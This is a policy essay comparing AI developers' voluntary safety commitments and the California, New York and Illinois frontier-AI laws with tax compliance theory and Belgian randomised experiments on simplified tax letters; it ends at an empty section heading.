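# Compliance costs and the reliability of voluntary AI safety commitments

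## What AI companies have promised and what compliance means

Voluntary AI safety commitments are AI companies' public promises about how they will build, test and release their models. The most important come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, to protect the models from theft and misuse, and to report what they find. They have made such promises to the White House, at an international summit in Seoul and in their own policies. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws that require the largest developers to follow those policies.

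Observers disagree about how to get companies to keep their promises. Some blame missed commitments mostly on cost and confusion, which simpler rules, templates and shared tools could reduce. Others expect a company to keep an expensive promise only when somebody checks and the company faces consequences for breaking it. Tax authorities have tried both approaches on large numbers of taxpayers over decades, so tax research offers evidence that the short history of AI commitments cannot.

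### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's summary, counts eight commitments and describes them as non-binding. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from a privacy advocacy group, lists security testing before release, sharing information about risks, and investment in cybersecurity. Other commitments covered marking AI-generated content and reporting publicly on what a model can and cannot do. The commitments took effect immediately, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and eight more firms, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, joined that September. Some of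 the commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had settled who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific about what a company should do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first. The list in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes companies outside the United States, such as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu.ai in China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures its models' risks and at what point it would consider a risk intolerable. If safeguards could not keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in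 The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). The law firm Freshfields notes that companies were also to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Outsiders can check whether a company met that deadline, but they can't as easily judge the level of its threshold, because each company chose its own.

Some developers had safety frameworks before Seoul. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. The details differ, but in most frameworks the developer names a dangerous capability, describes the tests that would reveal it, and lists the safeguards it will put in place if a model reaches the threshold. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report giving the test results and the safeguards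 it applied. The developer therefore writes the framework, runs the tests and judges the results. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI regimes by a Washington think tank, found the lightest requirements in the Seoul commitments and in a model framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. CSIS attributes this to companies wanting room to decide according to their own products and business models, rather than to a wish to do as little as possible.

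The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on every company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, with further duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. A company that declines to sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance another way. Like the American laws, the Code's safety and security chapter calls for a safety framework, risk assessment, mitigation and some publication. CSIS notes that the EU regime also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The regime applies to smaller models too, since the Act's main threshold is 10^25 computing operations used in training, a tenth of the American figure.

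### How three states made the companies' own frameworks binding

California went first with *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, autonomous crime or cyberattack, or escape from human control.

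The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using a model inside the company. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be part of a system card. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following its framework, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Failing to follow the framework is also a violation and can bring a fine.

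In SB 53, the legislature left the content of the promise almost entirely to the company. The law requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds but does not fix where they should lie, so two developers can fully comply while holding themselves to very different standards. This was partly a political choice. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a shutdown capability, safety protocols before training began and yearly independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* traces how legislators dropped each of these requirements from its successor. As a side effect, the design gives developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that writes precise and demanding rules for itself gives the state more to enforce than one that writes vague rules.

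SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks without anyone's approval. They must review the framework at least once a year, and if they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. As the statute is worded, a developer could relax a threshold that a new model was about to cross, release the model under the relaxed rule, and publish its justification some weeks later. This would not break its framework, though the developer could not mislead anyone about the change.

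New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was originally stricter than California's law but is now close to it. The amendments in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which Governor Hochul signed in March 2026, repeat California's requirement to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, mostly in the same words. One difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Another, which may matter more in the long run, is who can make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that the Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking power, whereas the California agency has no comparable power. New York could therefore tighten its requirements without a new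 statute.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, reports any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that no other American jurisdiction imposes such an audit. New York's legislature first passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped in negotiations that, according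 to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), industry heavily influenced. The Illinois audit measures a company against its own standards, so it can reveal broken commitments but is much less useful for identifying weak ones.

The main differences between the three laws are these:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) |
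|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| State body that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
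| Independent audit of compliance | Not required | Not required | Every year |

All three laws could still lose force. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the California and New York laws were prime targets for a federal challenge, since a presidential order directs agencies to contest state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Some in the industry appear to be adapting for now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that one company has issued a governance framework designed to match all three laws.

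The word "voluntary" therefore now covers commitments with different legal force. A company that joined the White House commitments in 2023 took on no legal duty. A company that signs the EU Code chooses one way to comply with a law that binds it whether or not it signs. A large developer operating in California can decide most of what its framework contains, but must then follow it. Older promises, such as the Seoul pledge not to develop a model whose risks the developer cannot contain, become enforceable under SB 53 only if the developer puts equivalent rules into its framework. A misleading public statement about such a pledge might still get the developer into legal trouble.

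### Four meanings of compliance

Saying that a company "complies with" a safety commitment can mean any of four things. The company may have signed the commitment, published the document it called for, done what that document describes, or kept the commitment unchanged, so that its original promise still applies when a hard case arises.

A hypothetical case shows how a developer can sign a commitment and publish a framework without adhering to it, or adhere to it without doing the promised tests. The developer signs the Seoul commitments and publishes its framework on time. The framework promises that, before public release, outside experts will test any model that passes a certain score on a biology exam. The developer's next model falls short of that score, so no outside tests are required. The model after that passes. If the developer releases it without the outside tests, it has not adhered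 to its framework. If it instead raises the required score above the model's result a week before release, it has adhered to the letter of its framework throughout, but the outside tests still do not take place.

The reliability of a commitment depends on adherence and stability, and signing and publishing are at most steps towards these. Signing and publishing attract attention partly because they are easy to count, since anyone can look up who signed at Seoul and whether a framework is on a company's website. But often only a company's own staff know whether it ran the tests it described, on the final version of the model and with enough effort to find a problem.

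Stability has to be interpreted carefully because not every revision weakens a promise. Tests go out of date, developers learn which safeguards work, and all three state laws require a yearly review. A change that makes a promise stricter, or replaces a broken test with a better one, does not reduce reliability. The worrying changes are those that weaken a promise around the time keeping it would become expensive. Telling the two kinds apart takes judgement, and a company can nearly always give a respectable reason for a change. Adherence is also an imperfect measure because it rises when promises get vaguer. A promise only to "consider" outside testing is hard to break, so a record of kept promises means little until someone has checked what was promised.

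### Two kinds of cost

Keeping a commitment takes money and time. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, separates administrative costs, such as producing the paperwork that a rule requires, from substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. The two kinds respond to different remedies. With tax, for example, filling in the return is an administrative cost and the tax itself is a substantive one, so a government can shorten the form without reducing anybody's tax bill.

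SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of their internal risk assessments, by default every three months. The cost of this is administrative, since staff collect existing results, write them up, and submit them. Holding back a finished model has a substantive cost. The institute's paper describes a hypothetical rule that would forbid developers to distribute the weights of their most advanced models for six months, and notes that automation could not remove the cost of waiting. The same kind of cost arises when a developer delays a release because its own framework requires better safeguards first. The developer may lose customers to a competitor during the delay, and a clearer reporting template would not prevent that loss.

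Some activities are close to the line between substantive and administrative. Running a dangerous-capability test is substantive because the company promised to test, while writing up the result is administrative. Hosting an auditor is also administrative because its purpose is to show compliance. Publishing a system card is harder to classify, because it is paperwork but also part of the promise if the company has promised to inform the public. Counting it as administrative keeps the parallel with the tax return. The compliance burden is the sum of both kinds of cost, and a claim that some measure "reduces the burden" is hard to assess without knowing which kind it reduces.

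### What tax can be compared with

A developer that tests its own model against its own threshold is in a similar position to a taxpayer. In many tax systems, people and firms report their own income, and the authority knows less about it than they do. The authority can examine only some returns, so it has to decide how much to spend on helping people file correctly and how much on catching those who do not. Tax authorities also have large populations, long records and the ability to send different letters to randomly chosen groups and compare what each group then pays, all of which AI governance lacks.

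AI commitments still differ greatly from taxes. They began as voluntary promises, although state laws now require some developers to follow their frameworks. Developers can amend those frameworks, even under the state laws, whereas taxpayers cannot change their tax rate. An auditor can often work out the tax owed from bank and payroll records, but competent experts may disagree about whether a safeguard was adequate. Tax authorities also deal with millions of taxpayers, most of whom have little influence over the law, while CSIS counts 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments, several of them among the richest companies in the world. The state laws have done little to reduce these last three differences.

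A trial could test whether lowering the cost of compliance raises adherence more than spending the same amount on audits and penalties. A regulator with a fixed budget would randomly divide comparable developers into two groups. It would pay for guidance, standard templates and shared tests for one group, and for inspectors and lawyers for the other. A year later, it would count the checkable promises each group had kept and those each had weakened before they fell due. Nobody is likely to run this experiment on a couple of dozen companies that watch one another closely. Still, the result would depend on why developers miss their commitments. The help should work if the paperwork is heavy and the wording unclear. But if the promised conduct would delay a valuable release, templates will change little, and the regulator would have to make the conduct itself cheaper or the breach more expensive.

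## What theories of tax compliance predict

Tax researchers have two main explanations for why people fail to pay what they owe. In the deterrence model, people and firms comply when the risk of being caught and punished outweighs the gain from breaking a rule. In the facilitation model, much non-compliance happens because rules are confusing and take effort to follow, so simpler rules and help raise compliance. Both models fit into one inequality, which also shows when each remedy should work.

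### The deterrence model

The deterrence model goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from spending his time and resources on something else. Offenders may therefore have the same motives as other people but face different costs and benefits. Becker's main question was how much a state should spend on enforcement. Catching and convicting people is expensive, so the best policy will usually leave some offences unpunished.

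Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer earns an income, y, which the tax authority cannot see without an audit, and chooses an amount, x, to declare. The tax rate is t. The audit probability, p, is the chance that the authority examines the return and finds the hidden income. If it does, the taxpayer pays a penalty rate, s, on the undeclared income. This rate covers both the tax and the fine, so it is higher than t.

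Without an audit the taxpayer keeps y − tx. With one, he keeps y − tx − s(y − x). On average he keeps y − tx − ps(y − x), so each extra dollar he declares costs him t and saves him ps. Evasion therefore pays on average when

ps < t.

A risk-averse taxpayer will still hide some income whenever doing so raises his expected income, because a small enough gamble of this kind is worth taking. But he will hide less than a taxpayer who cares only about expected income.

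Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the audit probability is 5%, and the fine is 75% of the tax evaded. Somebody who hides $10,000 of income saves $3,000 in tax. If the tax authority finds the income, he pays the $3,000 plus a fine of $2,250, for a total of $5,250. At a 5% audit probability, evasion therefore costs him $262.50 on average. To make evasion unprofitable on average, the authority would have to raise the audit probability above about 57%, or the legislature would have to raise the fine to more than 19 times the tax evaded.

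When the fine is a multiple f of the tax evaded, as it is here, the tax rate doesn't affect whether evasion pays. If p is the probability of being caught, evasion pays when p(1 + f) < 1, whether the tax is 10% or 50%. The rate does matter if the law caps the fine at a fixed sum, because the gain from evasion keeps growing with the amount owed after the fine reaches the cap. This difference matters for AI companies because California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

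A taxpayer's expected cost depends only on the product of the audit probability and the penalty, so an authority could halve its audits, double the total penalty and leave that cost unchanged while spending less. Becker noted, however, that people with judicial experience commonly think the probability of conviction has more effect than the size of the punishment. Experiments on tax have not settled which has more effect. Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl's *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (2008) reviews some experiments in which higher fines raised compliance while higher audit probabilities did not, and others that found the reverse.

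### Why people comply more than the model predicts

Real audit rates are so low that the model seems to predict large-scale evasion. The IRS, the US tax authority, reports in the *Compliance presence* chapter of its data book for fiscal year 2025 that it examined 6.6% of the 2021 returns reporting incomes of $10 million or more, and 0.9% of those reporting between $1 million and $5 million. If these were the true chances of getting caught, the break-even fine would be about 14 times the tax evaded for the higher-income group and 110 times for the other. Yet the IRS projects that taxpayers paid about 85% of the tax due for 2022 voluntarily and on time.

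Part of the explanation is that the audit rate is a poor measure of the chance of detection. The IRS is more likely to audit a suspicious return than an average one. More importantly, it does much of its checking without an audit. Under third-party reporting, someone other than the taxpayer, such as an employer, tells the tax authority what the taxpayer earned. The IRS compares these reports with tax returns, and in fiscal year 2025 it closed 987,460 cases through this matching programme, about twice its 497,621 audits. An employee who leaves out his wages may therefore be almost certain to be caught, in which case even a small fine makes evasion unprofitable.

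The pattern of evasion fits this reply well. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) puts the misreporting rate at 1% for wages and 55% for the income of non-farm sole proprietors, about whom third parties report little or nothing. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of reporting alone, because employers also withhold tax from wages. Third-party reporting also doesn't explain why sole proprietors, whose audit risk is low, still report a good deal of income that nobody else reports.

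Taxpayers may overestimate the risk of detection. Kirchler and his co-authors argue that the perceived probability matters more than the actual one. In the example above, a taxpayer who believed the chance of detection was 60% would declare everything, even if the true figure was 5%. An authority can benefit from this mistake for years, but the benefit may shrink as taxpayers gain experience. Earlier audits have only a weak effect on later compliance, and one explanation in the review is that the audit turned out less badly than the taxpayer had feared.

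People may also pay because they think they should. Kirchler and colleagues point to many studies in which the vast majority of citizens were willing to pay tax, and most took the legitimacy of the system for granted. This explanation is plausible but the hardest to test, because a moral motive inferred from the fact that someone paid can explain any level of compliance. The explanation is useful only when someone measures the motive separately from payment or tries to change it.

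### Adding the cost of complying

In the deterrence model, declaring income costs a taxpayer nothing beyond the tax itself, because the model leaves out paperwork. De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2020), in *How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, added the cost of paperwork and a moral cost. They used the extended model to interpret trials in Belgium, where simpler letters raised compliance, threats raised it further and moral appeals did not help.

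Their taxpayer chooses how much to declare so as to keep the sum of four costs as low as possible. If each cost rises in a straight line with the amount declared or hidden, he complies when

t + c ≤ n + m.

The left side is what compliance costs him, and the right side is what it saves him. The four terms are:

- t, the tax itself.
- c, the cost of complying, which includes the hassle of filing and paying, the attention needed to work out what to do, and any dislike of paying beyond the loss of the money.
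- n, the cost of not complying, which includes the fines and other enforcement that the taxpayer can expect, and whatever he spends on hiding the income.
- m, the moral cost of not complying, which depends on whether he thinks the tax system is fair, values what the government does with the money, and believes that other people pay.

The deterrence model is the special case in which paperwork costs nothing (c = 0), conscience plays no role (m = 0), and n equals the expected penalty, ps. The taxpayer then complies exactly when t ≤ ps, meaning that evasion would save no more than the expected penalty.

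In this model, simplification lowers c but doesn't change t, the tax owed. Removing paperwork can therefore change the taxpayer's decision only if n + m is at least t but less than t + c, meaning he is willing to pay the tax and is put off only by the trouble of paying it. If t is greater than n + m, he won't comply even with no paperwork.

Suppose a translator owes €40 in tax on some weekend work. The form would take her three hours, which she values at €60. If she doesn't file, she has a one-in-four chance of a €200 bill, an expected cost of €50, and she would feel guilt that she would pay €20 to avoid. Filing would cost her €100 in tax and time, compared with €70 for not filing, so she does not file. The tax authority then introduces a form that takes half an hour, or €10 of her time. Filing now costs her €50, so she files and pays.

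Suppose a builder owes €5,000 in tax on cash jobs, and completing the form to declare the income would cost him another €60. If he doesn't declare it, he has a 5% chance of being caught and owing the tax plus a 75% fine, €8,750 in all. His expected loss from evading is €437.50, and guilt would bother him as much as losing another €500. Declaring would therefore cost him €5,060 and save him €937.50. If the tax authority filled in the whole form for him, declaring would still cost €5,000. The authority could change his mind with audits alone only by raising his chance of being caught to just over 52%.

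The terms are less separate in practice than in the model. A shorter letter may also make the penalty easier to notice, which raises the taxpayer's perceived n. Taxpayers who respect an authority more because it explains itself clearly have a higher m. A taxpayer who misunderstands the rules may make a mistake without ever comparing costs, and the model can represent this confusion only as a very high c. These effects make help more useful than the inequality suggests, but none seems likely to change the builder's decision.

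De Neve and colleagues also conclude from the model that a tax authority should divide its budget so that an extra euro of revenue costs the same to raise with every tool. Some authorities pursue late payers until nearly everyone has paid, so a clearer letter benefits them mostly by saving money on later enforcement. AI commitments offer little saving of this kind, because no agency routinely pursues developers until they have kept every promise.

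### The four terms for an AI developer

The inequality carries over to a frontier developer deciding whether to keep a safety commitment:

| Term | Taxpayer | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| t | Tax owed | Substantive cost: testing, safeguards, security, delayed or forgone releases |
| c | Trouble of filing and paying | Administrative cost: reading rules, writing up results, filing reports, hosting auditors |
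| n | Expected fines and pursuit, effort of hiding income | Expected fines, business lost after exposure, effort of concealment |
| m | Discomfort at not paying one's share | Discomfort among leaders and staff at breaking a safety promise |

The quarterly risk summary that SB 53 requires resembles the translator's form. Once a developer has done the assessments, t is small and most of the remaining cost is writing, so a good template could determine whether the developer complies. Holding back a finished model is closer to the builder's case. A commitment can also move from one case to the other. A promise to add safeguards above a certain threshold costs little while every model stays below it, but may become very expensive when a model crosses it. A long record of keeping the promise while it cost little is therefore weak evidence that the developer will keep it after that point.

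A developer's compliance cost, t, also differs from a tax in ways that could make it smaller or larger. A taxpayer gets almost nothing back from his own payment, whereas a safeguard may prevent an accident that would have driven away the developer's customers. But a delay hurts the developer more when competitors are about to release similar models.

The biggest difference from taxpayers is that a developer can also rewrite its framework. It then weighs keeping its promise against breaking it or changing it, and changing it may involve little more than publishing a justification and facing some criticism. If rewriting is the least burdensome option, a larger fine for breaches will not produce more testing. It may even encourage developers to weaken their promises earlier, before they breach them.

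Some broken commitments are also easier to detect than others. A missing system card is easy to spot, but a skipped internal test, like a sole proprietor's cash income, is hard for outsiders to see. The tax figures suggest that companies will keep their commitments much more reliably when others can observe whether they do.

### Power and trust

The inequality adds fear of punishment and moral obligation together as separate amounts. Kirchler and his co-authors argue that the two affect each other. Their "slippery slope" framework has two dimensions, power and trust. Power is taxpayers' belief that the authority can detect and punish evasion. It produces enforced compliance, in which people pay because evasion looks too costly. Trust is taxpayers' general opinion that the authority is benevolent and works for the common good. It produces voluntary compliance, in which people pay because they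 feel obliged to.

In the slippery slope framework, either the authority's power or taxpayers' trust in it can lead to high compliance, with diminishing returns. Increasing one matters most when the other is low, and a change in one can alter the other. Honest taxpayers may interpret frequent or hostile audits as distrust. They then cooperate less, the authority audits harder, and trust falls again. But audits can also build trust, since honest taxpayers like to see evaders caught. The effect depends on how people interpret the audits, which makes the framework flexible but hard to refute, because power or trust may explain a rise in compliance after audits and lost trust can explain a fall.

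Simplification has a larger role here than in the four-term model. Kirchler and colleagues expect simpler tax laws, better service and education to increase trust, which in turn increases voluntary compliance. They also warn that severe penalties for honest mistakes seem unfair and can make people less willing to cooperate.

Prinz, Muehlbacher and Kirchler (2014), in *The slippery slope framework on tax compliance*, later gave the framework a mathematical form by dividing taxpayers into compliance-minded and evasion-minded groups. Dimitras, Fourlas and colleagues (2025), in *Drivers of tax compliance*, used it to study voluntary and enforced compliance in a survey of 1,761 Greek micro-firms. Surveys suit a theory about attitudes, but owners' accounts of their own compliance may not match what they pay.

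The framework predicts that, without sanctions, compliance will depend on trust. Where trust is also low, compliance falls to its minimum. At maximum trust, the lack of sanctions would make no difference, but the psychologists consider maximum trust unattainable. It is not obvious whom AI developers would have to trust. No authority could fine developers for breaking the Seoul commitments, so a developer's willingness to keep them may have depended more on whether it expected its competitors to do the same. The review supports this to some extent, since taxpayers are more likely to evade if they believe that evasion is common and accepted in their own group.

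### Help first, with sanctions behind it

Responsive regulation is a procedure for combining help and punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, advise a regulator to begin with persuasion and become tougher only if the firm fails to cooperate. In their example, an inspector first tries to talk the firm into compliance. If that fails, the agency escalates through a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator becomes lenient again. They draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom.

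The argument rests partly on game theory. The political scientist John Scholz modelled regulation as a repeated game in which the firm and the regulator both do better if they cooperate, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. The regulator will often get the best results by cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, and then forgiving it. Braithwaite reached the same conclusion through interviews and observation in industries such as coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He found that managers cared about both profit and doing the right thing, and that the stronger motive varied with the situation. A regulator that only persuades encourages profit-seekers to cheat, while one that constantly punishes insults people who meant to comply and teaches the industry to resist.

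A range of sanctions works better than a single drastic one. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* gives the example of an agency whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. The agency could hardly ever use this power, so broadcasters have little reason to fear it over an ordinary breach. Escalation also discourages firms from delaying compliance in the hope of negotiating a more lenient deal, because waiting moves them up the pyramid to harsher sanctions.

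The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than its popularity might suggest. A study of 96 Australian agencies identified a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them, which fits the theory. But the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others, and Braithwaite presented the idea as tentative. The theory's supporters also acknowledge that a purely profit-seeking firm will cheat when the regulator starts with persuasion if the firm expects to meet that regulator only once. Frontier developers deal with the same agencies repeatedly, but a developer that expected one release to give it a decisive lead might act as if it would never deal with them again.

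Two parts of the theory are especially relevant to AI. Braithwaite argues that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. The book also proposes "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. SB 53 follows much of this design, but no official has to ratify a firm's framework before it takes effect. The law's enforcement pyramid is also short, because there is no licence that an agency could revoke.

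Ayres and Braithwaite expect that without any sanctions, firms would regulate themselves less and persuasion would be less successful, but compliance would not collapse completely. They cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his work at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably comply, but only if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures are one administrator's impression of wartime price controls, so they may not hold elsewhere. Braithwaite's fieldwork gives some reason for optimism about the unconditional group. Even where the authorities never prosecuted, he often saw profit-making nursing homes agree to costly improvements because the law required them or because an inspector had convinced them that residents would benefit.

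## Randomised experiments on simpler letters, threats and audits

Experiments in Belgium and Minnesota each tested help and threats on comparable taxpayers. Their results differ but are compatible, because the Belgian experiment dealt with missed deadlines and the Minnesota one with hidden income. In Belgium, clearer letters did about as much as added threats to get people to file and pay on time, and far more among late payers. In Minnesota, the threat of an audit led most taxpayers to report more of their income, and an offer of help did not.

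Both experiments assigned the letters at random, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. Random assignment is especially important for audits, because otherwise a comparison of audited and unaudited taxpayers would mix the effect of the audit with the effect of whatever had made the authority suspicious.

### What the Belgian letters changed

De Neve and colleagues ran four experiments with the Belgian tax administration, covering the fiscal years 2014 to 2016. They assigned people to groups by the last two digits of their national identity number or by their day of birth within the month. Three of the experiments compared the administration's usual letter with a simpler one, for the tax bill, the reminder to people who had missed the payment deadline, and the reminder to people who had not filed a return.

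The simpler letters kept the information a taxpayer needed to act and cut most of the rest. Colour or boxes drew attention to points such as the deadline, and most letters addressed the taxpayer by name. The filing reminder went from two pages to one.

Some taxpayers received a simplified letter with an added message. The deterrence messages gave the average cost of paying late (€209) or warned late filers of a fine of €50 to €1,250 and a tax increase of 10% to 200%. The moral messages said that Belgians pay 95% of taxes on time, or that taxes fund services such as health care and education.

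| Letter | Taxpayers | Outcome | Result with old letter | Effect of simpler letter | Further effect of deterrence message | Further effect of moral message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax bill | 1,216,317 | Paid within 60 days | 72.8% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points | −0.1 points |
| Payment reminder, 2014 | 229,751 | Paid within 14 days | 44.7% | +10.2 points | +1.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Payment reminder, 2015 | 202,730 | Paid within 14 days | 41.8% | +10.7 points | +1.4 points | −1.2 points |
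| Filing reminder | 148,925 | Filed within 21 days | 31.7% | +2.6 points | +2.8 points | Not tested |

"Paid" in the table includes people who paid only part of what they owed. The simpler letter had its largest effect on late payers, probably because their old letter was the worst. It was long and technical, with the important information scattered among details that only the administration needed. The old tax bill already grouped the required steps together, so there was less to improve.

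The timing of the payments suggests that the simpler letters worked mainly by making the deadline easy to notice. Most of the increase in payments from the simplified tax bill came in the last week before payment was due. Leaving out the taxpayer's name made no difference.

The wording of the threat also mattered in the 2015 payment reminder. Stating the average penalty raised payment by 0.9 points. When the administration added that it might seize the person's income or assets, the gain was 2.4 points.

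The fourth experiment also tested moral appeals. Online filers saw a pie chart of government spending either before or after they completed their returns. In a survey, those who saw it beforehand knew more about how the government spent their taxes and agreed more with the spending. But they did not report more income, and they were no more likely to think that people should be honest on their returns.

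### Why the gain shrank to one point

The simpler payment reminder's lead shrank over time. In 2014 it was 10.3 percentage points after 14 days, 6.9 after 30 days and 1 after 180 days. (The 14-day figure differs slightly from the table's because it comes from a separate estimate.) By day 180, 84.5% of the people who had received the old letter had paid, and the administration had begun to pursue those who still owed money with registered letters, bailiffs and garnishments, which take the debt directly from a person's income or assets.

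The simpler letter might therefore have only hurried people who would have paid soon anyway, or it might have persuaded people who would otherwise have paid only under pressure. To find out which, De Neve and colleagues used a debt threshold, unknown to the public, above which the administration enforced more often. People who owed slightly more or slightly less than the threshold should be very similar. But among those who got the old letter, the chance of facing enforcement rose from 21% to about 36% at the threshold, and the share who had paid after 180 days rose by 6.1 percentage points.

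An extra 14.6 points of enforcement therefore produced an extra 6.1 points of payment, or about 0.42 payers for each additional person pursued. This ratio gives an estimate of how many people would have paid if the administration had pursued nobody. Just below the threshold, 81.3% of people with the old letter paid and 21% faced enforcement, so without enforcement the share would have been

81.3 − (21.0 × 0.42) ≈ 72.5%.

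Among people with the simpler letter, 85.7% paid and 13.2% faced enforcement, which produced about 0.41 payers for each person pursued. Their share would have been

85.7 − (13.2 × 0.41) ≈ 80.2%.

The difference is 7.7 points. The simpler letter had an unusually large effect on people near the threshold, at 15.1 points after 14 days compared with 10.3 points among all late payers. Scaling the 7.7 points down in the same proportion gives about 5.3 points for all late payers, though the paper's introduction reports 5.2.

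This estimate is much less secure than the experimental results. It assumes that enforcement has the same effect on people the administration pursues even below the threshold as on those it pursues only above it. One input, the change in the letter's effect at the threshold, was not statistically significant. The calculation also removes enforcement only after people have read the letter. De Neve and colleagues acknowledge that a reminder's effect depends on what people expect the administration to do next, so a country that never enforced its taxes might gain much less from clear reminders.

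People who received the simpler letter were also 1.3 percentage points more likely to pay on time the following year, but the effect was no longer statistically significant the year after that. Among people who were late in both years, the simpler letter worked about as well the second time. The deterrence messages had no detectable effect in later years.

### Was simplification six times as cost-effective?

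De Neve and colleagues conclude that the simpler reminder was six times as cost-effective as standard enforcement. The redesign and colour printing cost €79,550, or €0.39 for each of about 205,000 letters. They estimate that, without enforcement, each letter would have raised an extra €7.53 near the threshold, at a cost of about €0.05 per euro raised. The extra enforcement above the threshold cost €1.85 per taxpayer and raised about €6, or €0.31 per euro raised.

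These figures come from small debts. Payments near the threshold averaged about €98, while the average late payer owed €1,891. However, the size of the debt cancels out when the two methods are compared. Each additional person who paid cost about €5 with the letter and €30 with enforcement. Using the 5.3-point estimate for all late payers instead of the 7.7 points raises the letter's cost to about €7 per additional payer. The letter is then roughly four times as cost-effective as enforcement, provided that enforcement costs the same and works equally well on larger debts. That assumption may not hold, since the administration uses bailiffs mostly for large debts, and each bailiff action costs around €200.

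De Neve and colleagues also make a larger claim that is harder to accept, that enforcement would have cost €5.4 million to raise as much from all late payers as the simpler letter could have raised. They apply the cost of €0.31 per euro raised, which comes from payments of about €98, to payments that averaged €1,615. But garnishing a debt sixteen times as large is unlikely to cost sixteen times as much. At €30 per additional payer, securing the same number of payments would cost about €330,000.

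The sixfold advantage also depends on assuming that there was no enforcement. With enforcement in place, the letter raised the share of people who eventually paid by only 1 percentage point, so each additional payer cost about €39, slightly more than one gained through enforcement. The letter still saved the administration about €700,000 in enforcement, nearly nine times what it cost. This saving comes directly from the randomised comparison, so it is better evidence for simplification than the six-to-one ratio.

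An administration can also replace a bad letter with a clear one only once, so the half-point gain from the tax bill may be a better guide to what the next improvement would achieve. The enforcement in the comparison was debt collection, so the ratio doesn't show whether clear letters are better value than audits.

### What the Belgian comparison leaves open

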